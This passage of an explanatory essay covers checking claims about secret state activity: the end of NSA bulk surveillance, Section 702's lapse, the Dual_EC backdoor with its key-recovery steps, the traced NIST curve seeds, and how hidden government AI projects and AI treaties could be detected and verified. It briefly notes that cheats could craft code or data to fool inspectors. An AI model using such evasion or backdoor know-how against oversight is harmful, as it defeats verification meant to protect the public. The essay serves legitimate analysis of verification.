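| Programme | When it stopped | When the public learned | Other ways to do similar work |
|---|---|---|---|
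| Bulk email records | December 2011 | June 2013 | Collection abroad; Section 702 |
| Bulk phone records | November 2015 | In advance, through the 2015 law | Court-approved requests to phone companies |
| Reformed phone programme | Around early 2019 | March 2019 (unofficially), August 2019 (officially) | FBI requests for individuals' records; possibly collection abroad |

Senator Richard Burr, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the same distinction when Section 215 was about to expire. He said the president could use Executive Order 12333 to carry out such surveillance without Congress, according to *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* (Herchenroeder, 2020). His statement was not evidence that anyone was doing so. The Board had written an in-depth report on the order but refused to release it, at the direction of intelligence officials, so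 outsiders could not use it to test Burr's claim.

Agencies can also buy data. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial companies. These differed from the old email records and did not contain what people wrote. But the purchases needed no order from the surveillance court, so the end of the earlier programmes did not prevent them.

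A more useful promise would describe the activity, for example that no analyst will follow chains of contacts through Americans' records, from any source, without a court order. Checking that promise would require access to every database that might hold such records and to the rules for searching them. Outsiders will not get that access, so they depend on overseers with security clearances who can look beyond a single named programme.

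### The Board since 2025

The Board that tested the claim of 54 cases can no longer do the same work because it lacks the three members the law requires for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump's administration dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*).

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had criticised the NSA in 2009, ruled their removal unlawful and ordered their reinstatement. That July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, put the order on hold. It then paused the case until the Supreme Court had decided a similar dispute over another agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

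The Supreme Court ruled in mid-2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as summarised in Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. LeBlanc and Felten are therefore unlikely to win their appeal, which still seemed to be open in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued their side. Even if they won, the Board would still lack a quorum. Felten could have served only until January 2026, so the Board would have two members at most unless the Senate confirmed someone new.

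The remaining member, Beth Williams, has kept the Board publishing. Williams explained that the full Board adopted a policy in October 2024 letting its professional staff release reports as long as one member is in office. In April the staff used that policy to release PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which supported the surveillance. Wyden dismissed the report as the work of a former Trump appointee after an illegal purge, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The Board replied that it was following rules the full membership had approved.

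Outsiders have less reason to rely on the Board's conclusions when it has only one member, because no other member can publish a dissent based on the same classified files. In 2014, readers could see where members appointed from both parties agreed and disagreed. The Board also found Section 702 valuable then, and Williams's background does not make the staff's findings wrong.

### Section 702 in late 2026

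Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Democrats had turned against renewing it after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

The surveillance has continued. The secret court reportedly approved it for another year in March 2026, and the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) that the law lets existing orders run their full term. Phone and internet companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Two senators asked the government to publish the March order within 15 days, but it had apparently not done so by 22 June.

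NPR reported that the programme targets hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year. The government says over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on information the programme collects. As with the 54 cases, that figure measures how often officials use the information, but doesn't show how often it affects the outcome.

In November 2026 senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Wyden and other critics opposed renewal without major reforms. They have long demanded that officials get a warrant before searching the collected messages for an American's communications.

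If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval ends, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Six days before the law expired, however, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap.

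## Suspected backdoors in US cryptography standards

The NSA spies on communications and also helps to write the public standards that protect them. Anyone can read and test these standards, so the only secrets are what their designers knew and intended. Critics have long suspected the agency of planting backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let anyone who knows a secret bypass the protection. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall that in the early 1990s supporters of RSA, a rival method, claimed that a signature standard developed by the NSA had a backdoor.

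Two later suspicions concern standards published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The suspicion about a random number generator called Dual_EC is probably justified, but the one about the curves used in many digital signatures is probably not.

### Random numbers and elliptic curves

Secret keys must be unpredictable, so computers need a steady supply of random numbers. They collect a little physical randomness, then use an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to produce many numbers from it. The generator uses a secret number, its internal state, to calculate each output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can usually calculate all later outputs.

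Computers send some random numbers openly when they set up a secure connection, and use others to make secret keys. A random number generator is therefore safe only if nobody can work out its internal state from the public numbers.

An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use the term, is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy

*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*

where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. There is a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*, which a computer can calculate quickly even if *s* is enormous. But on a well-chosen curve there is no publicly known practical way to work out *s* from *P* and *sP*.

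### The number behind Dual_EC

NIST approved Dual_EC in June 2006 as one of four generators. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, on a curve called P-256. If the state is *s*, and x( ) means the *x*-coordinate of a point, the generator calculates:

output = x(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(*sP*)

The curve has a prime number of points, which guarantees that some number *e* satisfies *P* = *eQ*. Someone who knows *e* can find the next state from the output:

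1. Try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them give the *x*-coordinate of a point on the curve.
2. Work out that point for each one. (There are two, and either will do.) For the correct guess, the point is *sQ*.
3. Multiply the point by *e*. Since *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, the *x*-coordinate of the result is the next state.
4. Eliminate the wrong guesses by checking their predictions against the next few bytes of output.

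For example, if *e* were 3 and *s* were 7, the output would come from 7*Q*. Multiplying by 3 gives 21*Q*, which is the same point as 7*P*.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, describe testing it with their own *Q*. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

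Nobody could practically calculate *e* from the published points, but a designer could have picked a random number *d*, published *Q* = *dP*, and easily derived *e* from *d*. A point made this way looks like any other, so mathematics alone could not show whether the designer knew *e*. Shumow and Ferguson had shown only that whoever chose *Q* could have known *e*, and they therefore said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

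### How the NSA chose the points

Some of the people writing the standard had asked about *Q* years earlier. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an October 2004 email exchange between John Kelsey of NIST and Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the generator at a workshop. Johnson wrote that *Q* was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key would be the secret needed for the attack.

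Johnson added that there was another way to generate *Q*, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and did not allow him to discuss it publicly. If he was right about the private key, whoever made *Q* had that key at least briefly and may have kept it. But Johnson did not work for the NSA, and he did not explain in his email how he knew.

According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST added instructions for users who wanted to make their own points, but only products using the NSA's points could get government certification. In November 2007, NIST refused to withdraw Dual_EC, saying it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. The lack of evidence was weak reassurance, because someone who knew *e* could record internet traffic and decrypt it in private, leaving nothing for NIST to find.

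Richard George, a former technical director in the NSA's defensive branch, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted Dual_EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose it because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". Dual_EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But Reuters had reported in December 2013 that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in one of RSA's products. George's account also doesn't explain why the agency would have rejected a safer way to choose *Q*.

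George also said that none of the critics had shown the attack working in real life. A group including Bernstein had published such a demonstration the month before. Because they did not know the secret behind the NSA's points, they substituted their own in several programs that secure web connections. With 16 processors, they broke a connection made by one version of RSA's software in under three seconds. Most of the other attacks took between one and about three hours.

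### What the leaks and the withdrawal added

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times used Snowden's files to report that classified NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness in a 2006 standard. The article did not name Dual_EC, but it mentioned that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007, which left little doubt that Dual_EC was meant. According to Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, another leaked document claimed that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard.

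These reports were the first strong public evidence of the NSA's intentions, which no analysis of the algorithm could have provided, but they were not proof. Even some of Dual_EC's harshest critics, on their website Project Bullrun, say only that it is "possible" that the generator was part of a deliberate attack.

NIST advised against using Dual_EC as soon as the reports appeared. In slides from December 2013, NIST confirmed that the points came from the generator's designers at the NSA and that such points could contain a backdoor. NIST (2014) then removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It published the final version of the guidance in June 2015.

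NIST's withdrawal of the generator is weak evidence about what the NSA did. NIST never said that anyone held the secret, and dropping a slow, distrusted generator would have been sensible even if the NSA had done nothing wrong.

### The Juniper case

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices. Customers, including the US government, used these devices to encrypt traffic between their networks. Juniper gave few details, so outside researchers took apart old versions of the software to see what had changed.

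In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found that Juniper had added Dual_EC in 2008 with its own *Q*, and that in 2012 somebody got into its source code and replaced that *Q* with another. The replacement required only one other change, to the expected answer in a self-test. Juniper then distributed the altered software for about three years.

During that time, Juniper told customers that two precautions protected them. It said it used its own points, which was no longer true. It also said it passed Dual_EC's output through a second generator, but a programming error meant this generator never ran in the default configuration. The laboratory that certified the product had missed the error. Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a *Q* whose secret they knew, and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic.

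The swap is the best public evidence that someone tried to exploit Dual_EC, because an intruder would have had little reason to replace *Q* without knowing the secret behind the new point. But it is not evidence either way about whether the NSA held the secret behind its own *Q*, which these devices did not use. Nobody has shown whether anyone knew the secret behind Juniper's original point. Testing the devices' output could not have exposed the swap, because the numbers looked just as random afterwards.

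The evidence about who was responsible is harder to check. In July 2020 Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the NSA's mechanism, according to Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). Two people familiar with the case had blamed China without describing their evidence, and Schneier (2020), in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, complained of "unsubstantiated claims and innuendo".

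In 2021 Bloomberg named a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. That is better evidence, but the public cannot examine the document.

Juniper's reasons for adopting Dual_EC are also unclear. The company has said it did so "at the request of a customer", which it refuses to name, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. Employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the algorithm. In 2018 NSA officials told Senator Wyden's staff about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but the agency later said it could not find the report.

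The most likely explanation is that the NSA designed Dual_EC as a backdoor and kept *e*. That would account for the choice of points, the payment to RSA and the leaked memos better than George's explanation. It is still an inference, and it is even less certain whether the agency ever used *e* to read anyone's messages. Anyone who has *e* could settle the first question by publishing it, because a computer could multiply *Q* by *e* and compare the result with *P* almost instantly. If the NSA deleted *e*, it has no comparable way to prove that.

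### Where the curve seeds came from

The second suspicion is about a set of standard curves for digital signatures, including P-256, that NIST published in 2000. For each curve, the designers put a 20-byte number called a seed through a hash function and used the output to set the coefficient *b*. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose the output in advance.

This stopped the designers from picking *b* directly, but they could still have tried many seeds. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could probably have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds, and the published seed would have looked ordinary. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, so outsiders could not tell how many it had tried.

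The most popular story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds by hashing a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. That year, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original phrases and promised to triple it if the winner gave it to charity.

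*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to an internal research version of its model Claude without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under half an hour. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) summarises the answer as "It's just timestamps".

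The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator available on many computers, started from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a seed, and moved on to the next 20 if the resulting curve failed the standard's tests.

Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, lists the clock reading and the position of each seed:

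| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Position among candidates | Usable seeds skipped first |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

All five seeds match, which cannot be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 candidates for each second would give only about 630 billion candidates in total. A 20-byte number has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so the chance that one of those candidates would match a particular seed by accident is about 1 in 10³⁶.

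### How much room is left for a backdoor

The discovery sharply limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. Valsorda assumes, generously, that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed. That gives about a billion choices, or 30 bits of freedom. This rules out a method that Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 for targeting a hypothetical class of weak curves, because the method needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many choices.

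A backdoor would now require a weakness that affects at least about one curve in a billion. The NSA would also have had to test up to a billion curves with the computers of 1997, when checking even one was cutting-edge work, and outside researchers would have to have missed the weakness ever since. Koblitz and Menezes had already argued in 2015 that a seed chosen to exploit such a long-hidden weakness was implausible.

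Researchers can still miss a weakness for decades, but if a weakness affected every elliptic curve, the NSA would have gained nothing by choosing a particular seed.

Valsorda's full list, which includes some less common curves, has 21 usable seeds, but the standards contain only 10 of them. He suspects a bug or an undocumented check but found no explanation that fits. Deliberately skipping seeds would have given the designers little extra choice, since three of the five main curves used the first usable seed and P-256 used the second.

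Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, notes that the origins of most of the curves' standard starting points, and of one seed from a less widely used family of curves, also remain unknown. Although the Dual_EC generator runs on P-256, the discovery doesn't clear it either, because its suspected backdoor is in the choice of *Q*.

### Evidence that anyone can recompute

Anyone who distrusts both Anthropic and the NSA can still run a short program to check where the seeds came from. The public cannot verify how the unreleased model found the answer or how long it took, but this does not make the answer less convincing. Few claims about secret programmes allow this kind of test. The IAEA's case against Iran, for example, depended partly on documents from governments it could not name.

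But recomputation worked here only because the NSA had used a simple generator. If it had used a good source of physical randomness, as a careful designer might, the seeds would have been just as free of manipulation, but nobody could have traced them. Designers who want outsiders to trust them therefore need to publish how they generated their numbers from the start.

Finding a meaningful origin for the seeds doesn't always rule out a backdoor. In *'Jerry Solinas deserves a raise' with Steve Weis* (2023), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, a guest predicted that "nobody serious" would worry about the seeds once someone found an English sentence behind them. But a sentence would have been weaker evidence than the clock readings, because a designer could have tried many different wordings until one produced a weak curve.

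Generating curves from famous constants has a milder version of the same problem. In 2005 a group called ECC Brainpool took the seeds for its curves from the digits of π and *e* (the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the secret in Dual_EC). Designers then have far less choice, but they can still decide which constant to use, which digit to start from and how to turn the digits into a curve. Six decisions with ten reasonable options each would allow a million curves.

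Designers could remove nearly all of that freedom by publishing the whole procedure first and then feeding it a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a future lottery draw. They could not search for a weak curve beforehand because they would not know the number.

For Dual_EC, a simpler precaution would have been enough. In January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that described both the backdoor and a way to avoid it, which was to hash a string and use the result as the *x*-coordinate of *Q*. Publishing the string would let anyone check the calculation. A dishonest designer could try many strings but would still have no practical way to find *e* for any of the resulting points. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could easily have generated a new *Q* this way and still let existing devices use the NSA's.

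## A secret government AI project: what could be detected

Once trained, the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are files that would fit on a few hard drives, but developers train them on many thousands of specialised chips that fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town. Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of finding a very large secret data centre. They would struggle to work out what it was doing, and would find it even harder to confirm that secret research had stopped.

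### What people have alleged

Nobody appears to have published good evidence that a government is running a secret frontier AI project or has stopped one. Most of the suspicion concerns China. In November 2024, a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. One of its members said China was "racing towards AGI". But the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

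The Wire China finds no signs of major Chinese investment in a project of that kind, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines. American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to lobby for military partnerships and lighter regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This lobbying is a good reason to ask for evidence of a Chinese project, but it doesn't show that none exists.

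The US government may know more than it publishes. In December 2026, the Washington Post reported that a new CIA unit briefs American AI companies on where Chinese work is advancing or struggling (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*), but the public cannot check those briefings.

The best-documented secret government model is Israeli. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian from March 2025, reported that the military intelligence unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three security sources confirmed this. An intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader had described it at a conference in Tel Aviv the year before, but hardly anyone had noticed. Together, these accounts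 are strong evidence that the project existed. The model is probably much less capable than frontier models, since one source put its training data at 100 billion words, whereas Meta trained Llama 3, a public model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

The evidence is weaker for the American accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained AI on smuggled American chips. In December 2025 Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on such chips. Two months later a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on them, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). The two accounts may have the same source. The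 official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the chips. If it did, finding no traces would not count against the accusation. DeepSeek is also a private company, so proving the smuggling would not prove that there was a state project.

A government may not need to build its own model. In September 2026, US officials described the early use of frontier models tuned for military work (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That month The Intercept revealed, from records it had sued to obtain, that the Pentagon had wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). If a government secretly adapts a company's model and runs it on existing computers, there may be no new building visible in satellite images.

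### Tracing the chips

To train its own frontier model, a government would need chips that very few companies can make. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Production and sales records are therefore a good place to start looking.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses such records to estimate how much computing power could be hidden. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Its figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

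Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, or group of connected chips. A cluster that size would be enormous, and nobody has suggested that one exists.

The million is an informed guess that depends on Epoch's estimate of total production being about right and on further tracing going as well as Epoch expects. Until it does, 4.5 million is the safer ceiling. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Its biggest weakness is that a government could secretly use chips that Epoch counts as traced because they belong to a known company. An outsider can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or what it is calculating. Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking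 only for large sites.

### Buildings, power and cooling

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Analysts measure the size of a site in H100 equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the equipment changes as sites get smaller:

| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling | How it looks from outside |
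|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd for a building of only about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Fits in a 12-metre container; 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100 equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents that a state is actively concealing, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

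The 10,000 figure relies on a single public test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. These detection rates don't show how well the software would find a site that a government had disguised, or how often it would mistake other buildings for data centres. Such mistakes matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so their threshold may be lower, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

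Electricity records could help investigators find a secret data centre because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most shops and offices do not. But bitcoin mines have the same pattern, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government is unlikely to arrange for people investigating its own secret project.

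Even a confirmed data centre may have nothing to do with a secret AI project. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and it probably missed some in China. An analyst who found another would still not know whether the government was training a model there or a company was running a shopping website.

### What a hidden cluster could do

Suppose that a government did manage to hide 100,000 H100-class chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that during training. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the cluster could perform:

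100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. The hidden cluster could therefore have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about five months. The best models of late 2026 may have needed considerably more operations, but developers disclose too little for a firm estimate.

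Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. At the same 40% use, hidden clusters of different sizes would reach those limits in:

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
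| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ computing operations would be the easiest to police, because breaking it within a year would take a cluster of roughly 80,000 chips or more. A government could break a limit of 10²⁴ in a month with 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a supermarket.

### Staff, spending and insiders

A secret AI project would need people with scarce skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, although counts range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. If dozens of well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, colleagues would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear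 fission and concluded that the work had become secret. A lack of publications is weaker evidence today because AI companies also keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

A Chinese project to build a chip-making machine shows how well a state can hide a project's staff. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of a kind of machine that only ASML sells. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers worked there under false names, with false identity cards, and that nobody outside was allowed to know what they were building.

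The wider effort involved thousands of engineers and had run for six years. The team had finished the prototype in early 2025, yet that April ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The machine had not yet made working chips, so that prediction may still be right, but the public did not know the prototype existed.

A research institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for specialists, one former ASML engineer's team had filed eight patents in 18 months, and Chinese auction sites were selling old ASML equipment. These public traces showed that China was working hard on the technology, which was already known, but the prototype itself was revealed by insiders. The Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters, so the account still depends mainly on those insiders. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether the agencies had already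 found out about the prototype.

Looking at spending is a poor way to find a secret AI project. At roughly $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, which is a lot for a laboratory but not for the armed forces of a large country. Intercepted messages could be much more revealing, since they might show what people intend to do with a data centre. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site that interception could reveal, and a government that intercepted such messages would have good reason not to publish the evidence.

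Insiders provided the best public evidence in both the Israeli and the Shenzhen cases. They can explain a project's purpose, which outsiders cannot learn from a photograph of a cooling tower. But insiders may not come forward for years, if at all, so the absence of a leak is weak evidence that there is no project.

### Why a halt is harder to confirm

If satellites found the 100,000-chip site and the government promised to stop training new models there, it could still use the chips to run existing models for hospitals, companies or its own civil servants. The building would stay warm and the cooling plant would keep running, so it would be very hard to tell from outside whether the work had changed.

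Switching the chips off would be much easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown, with inspectors continually checking that the power stays off, as the reliable last resort. However, the owner would also lose all the permitted uses of the chips. Most technical proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed to avoid that loss.

Research could continue even if all the large sites were shut down. Scher cites a 2025 study of the technical innovations behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary household owns but far too few for any known method to detect reliably. Scher also expresses this threshold as 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in under four days at 40% use.

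Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need to test them on bigger clusters, where their work is more likely to be noticed. A secret team with only a few chips could collect promising ideas during a halt but would have trouble finding out which ones work in large models. These ideas would still be useful to a government that expected the halt to end.

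AI may make small teams harder to find. If AI systems do most of the research, a government will need to recruit fewer human experts, and fewer people could leak. But Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Software is also easy to copy. A government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere, much as a biological weapons programme could regrow its stock from a vial. Inspectors have no equivalent of the uranium balance they used in South Africa, because copying a file uses up no material they could measure afterwards.

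Scher lists 28 measures that might help governments enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research, and considers whistleblowers the most promising way to find covert projects. They include:

- rewards and asylum for people who report secret work;
- interviews with researchers and officials;
- international search warrants;
- permanent auditors inside AI companies;
- tests for unexplained improvements in a developer's models.

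The last of these is useful because it measures results. If a government or company said it had stopped research but its models kept getting better, inspectors could demand an explanation. But this would work only for models that the developer let somebody test. Scher also guesses that banning the research would cut worldwide effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but admits that this is speculative. The estimate is least convincing for a secret state project, because the government would be ordering its researchers to break the ban and could protect them from prosecution.

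### How inspectors might check an agreement

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the most detailed plan for checking large-scale AI work, which they define as using thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the job into two parts. Inspectors must check that declared work is what the developer says it is, and they must check that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The plan has six layers:

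| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Unsolved technical problems; a supplier might tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs secure equipment and a reliable way to rerun work |
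| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without consent | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because they consider them less robust than the six layers.

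Technical checks in the sensor layer might require the developer to save regular records of the model and its training data during training. Inspectors would pick some sections of the training at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the sections were false, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. The comparison is difficult in practice, partly because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same answer twice, and partly because a cheat could design code or data to fool the check.

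Inspectors would then add up all the declared work and compare it with the total the data centre could have done, estimated from its electricity use. If they could estimate this total to within 10%, the 100,000-chip site could still run about 3.5 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations within that margin over 100 days, more than enough to break the two lower limits proposed. South Africa's waste records posed the same kind of problem.

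Rival states would also need somewhere to run tests without exposing their secrets to each other. In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties verify together. In principle, each side would inspect the building and computers before any secret material went in. A government could then load its model, both sides could watch the agreed tests run, and only the result would leave the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of proposals, Harack and colleagues propose on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and monitoring devices inside and outside the chips.

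This would do for AI models what an information barrier is supposed to do for warheads, and it has a similar weakness. Each side has to trust equipment that the other might have altered. Baker and colleagues list several things that engineers still have to develop or build:

- a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design;
- suitable network taps and tamper-proof cases for servers;
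- small clusters that rival states can secure together;
- tests that catch code or data designed to deceive inspectors.

Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until there is substantial progress on these problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need little new technology. They call the six layers "largely independent", but the three that depend on people seem less independent than that. If only a small and loyal group knew about a project, whistleblowing and interviews would both be likely to fail, and intelligence agencies would have fewer people to recruit or overhear.

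### Measuring missiles and testing software

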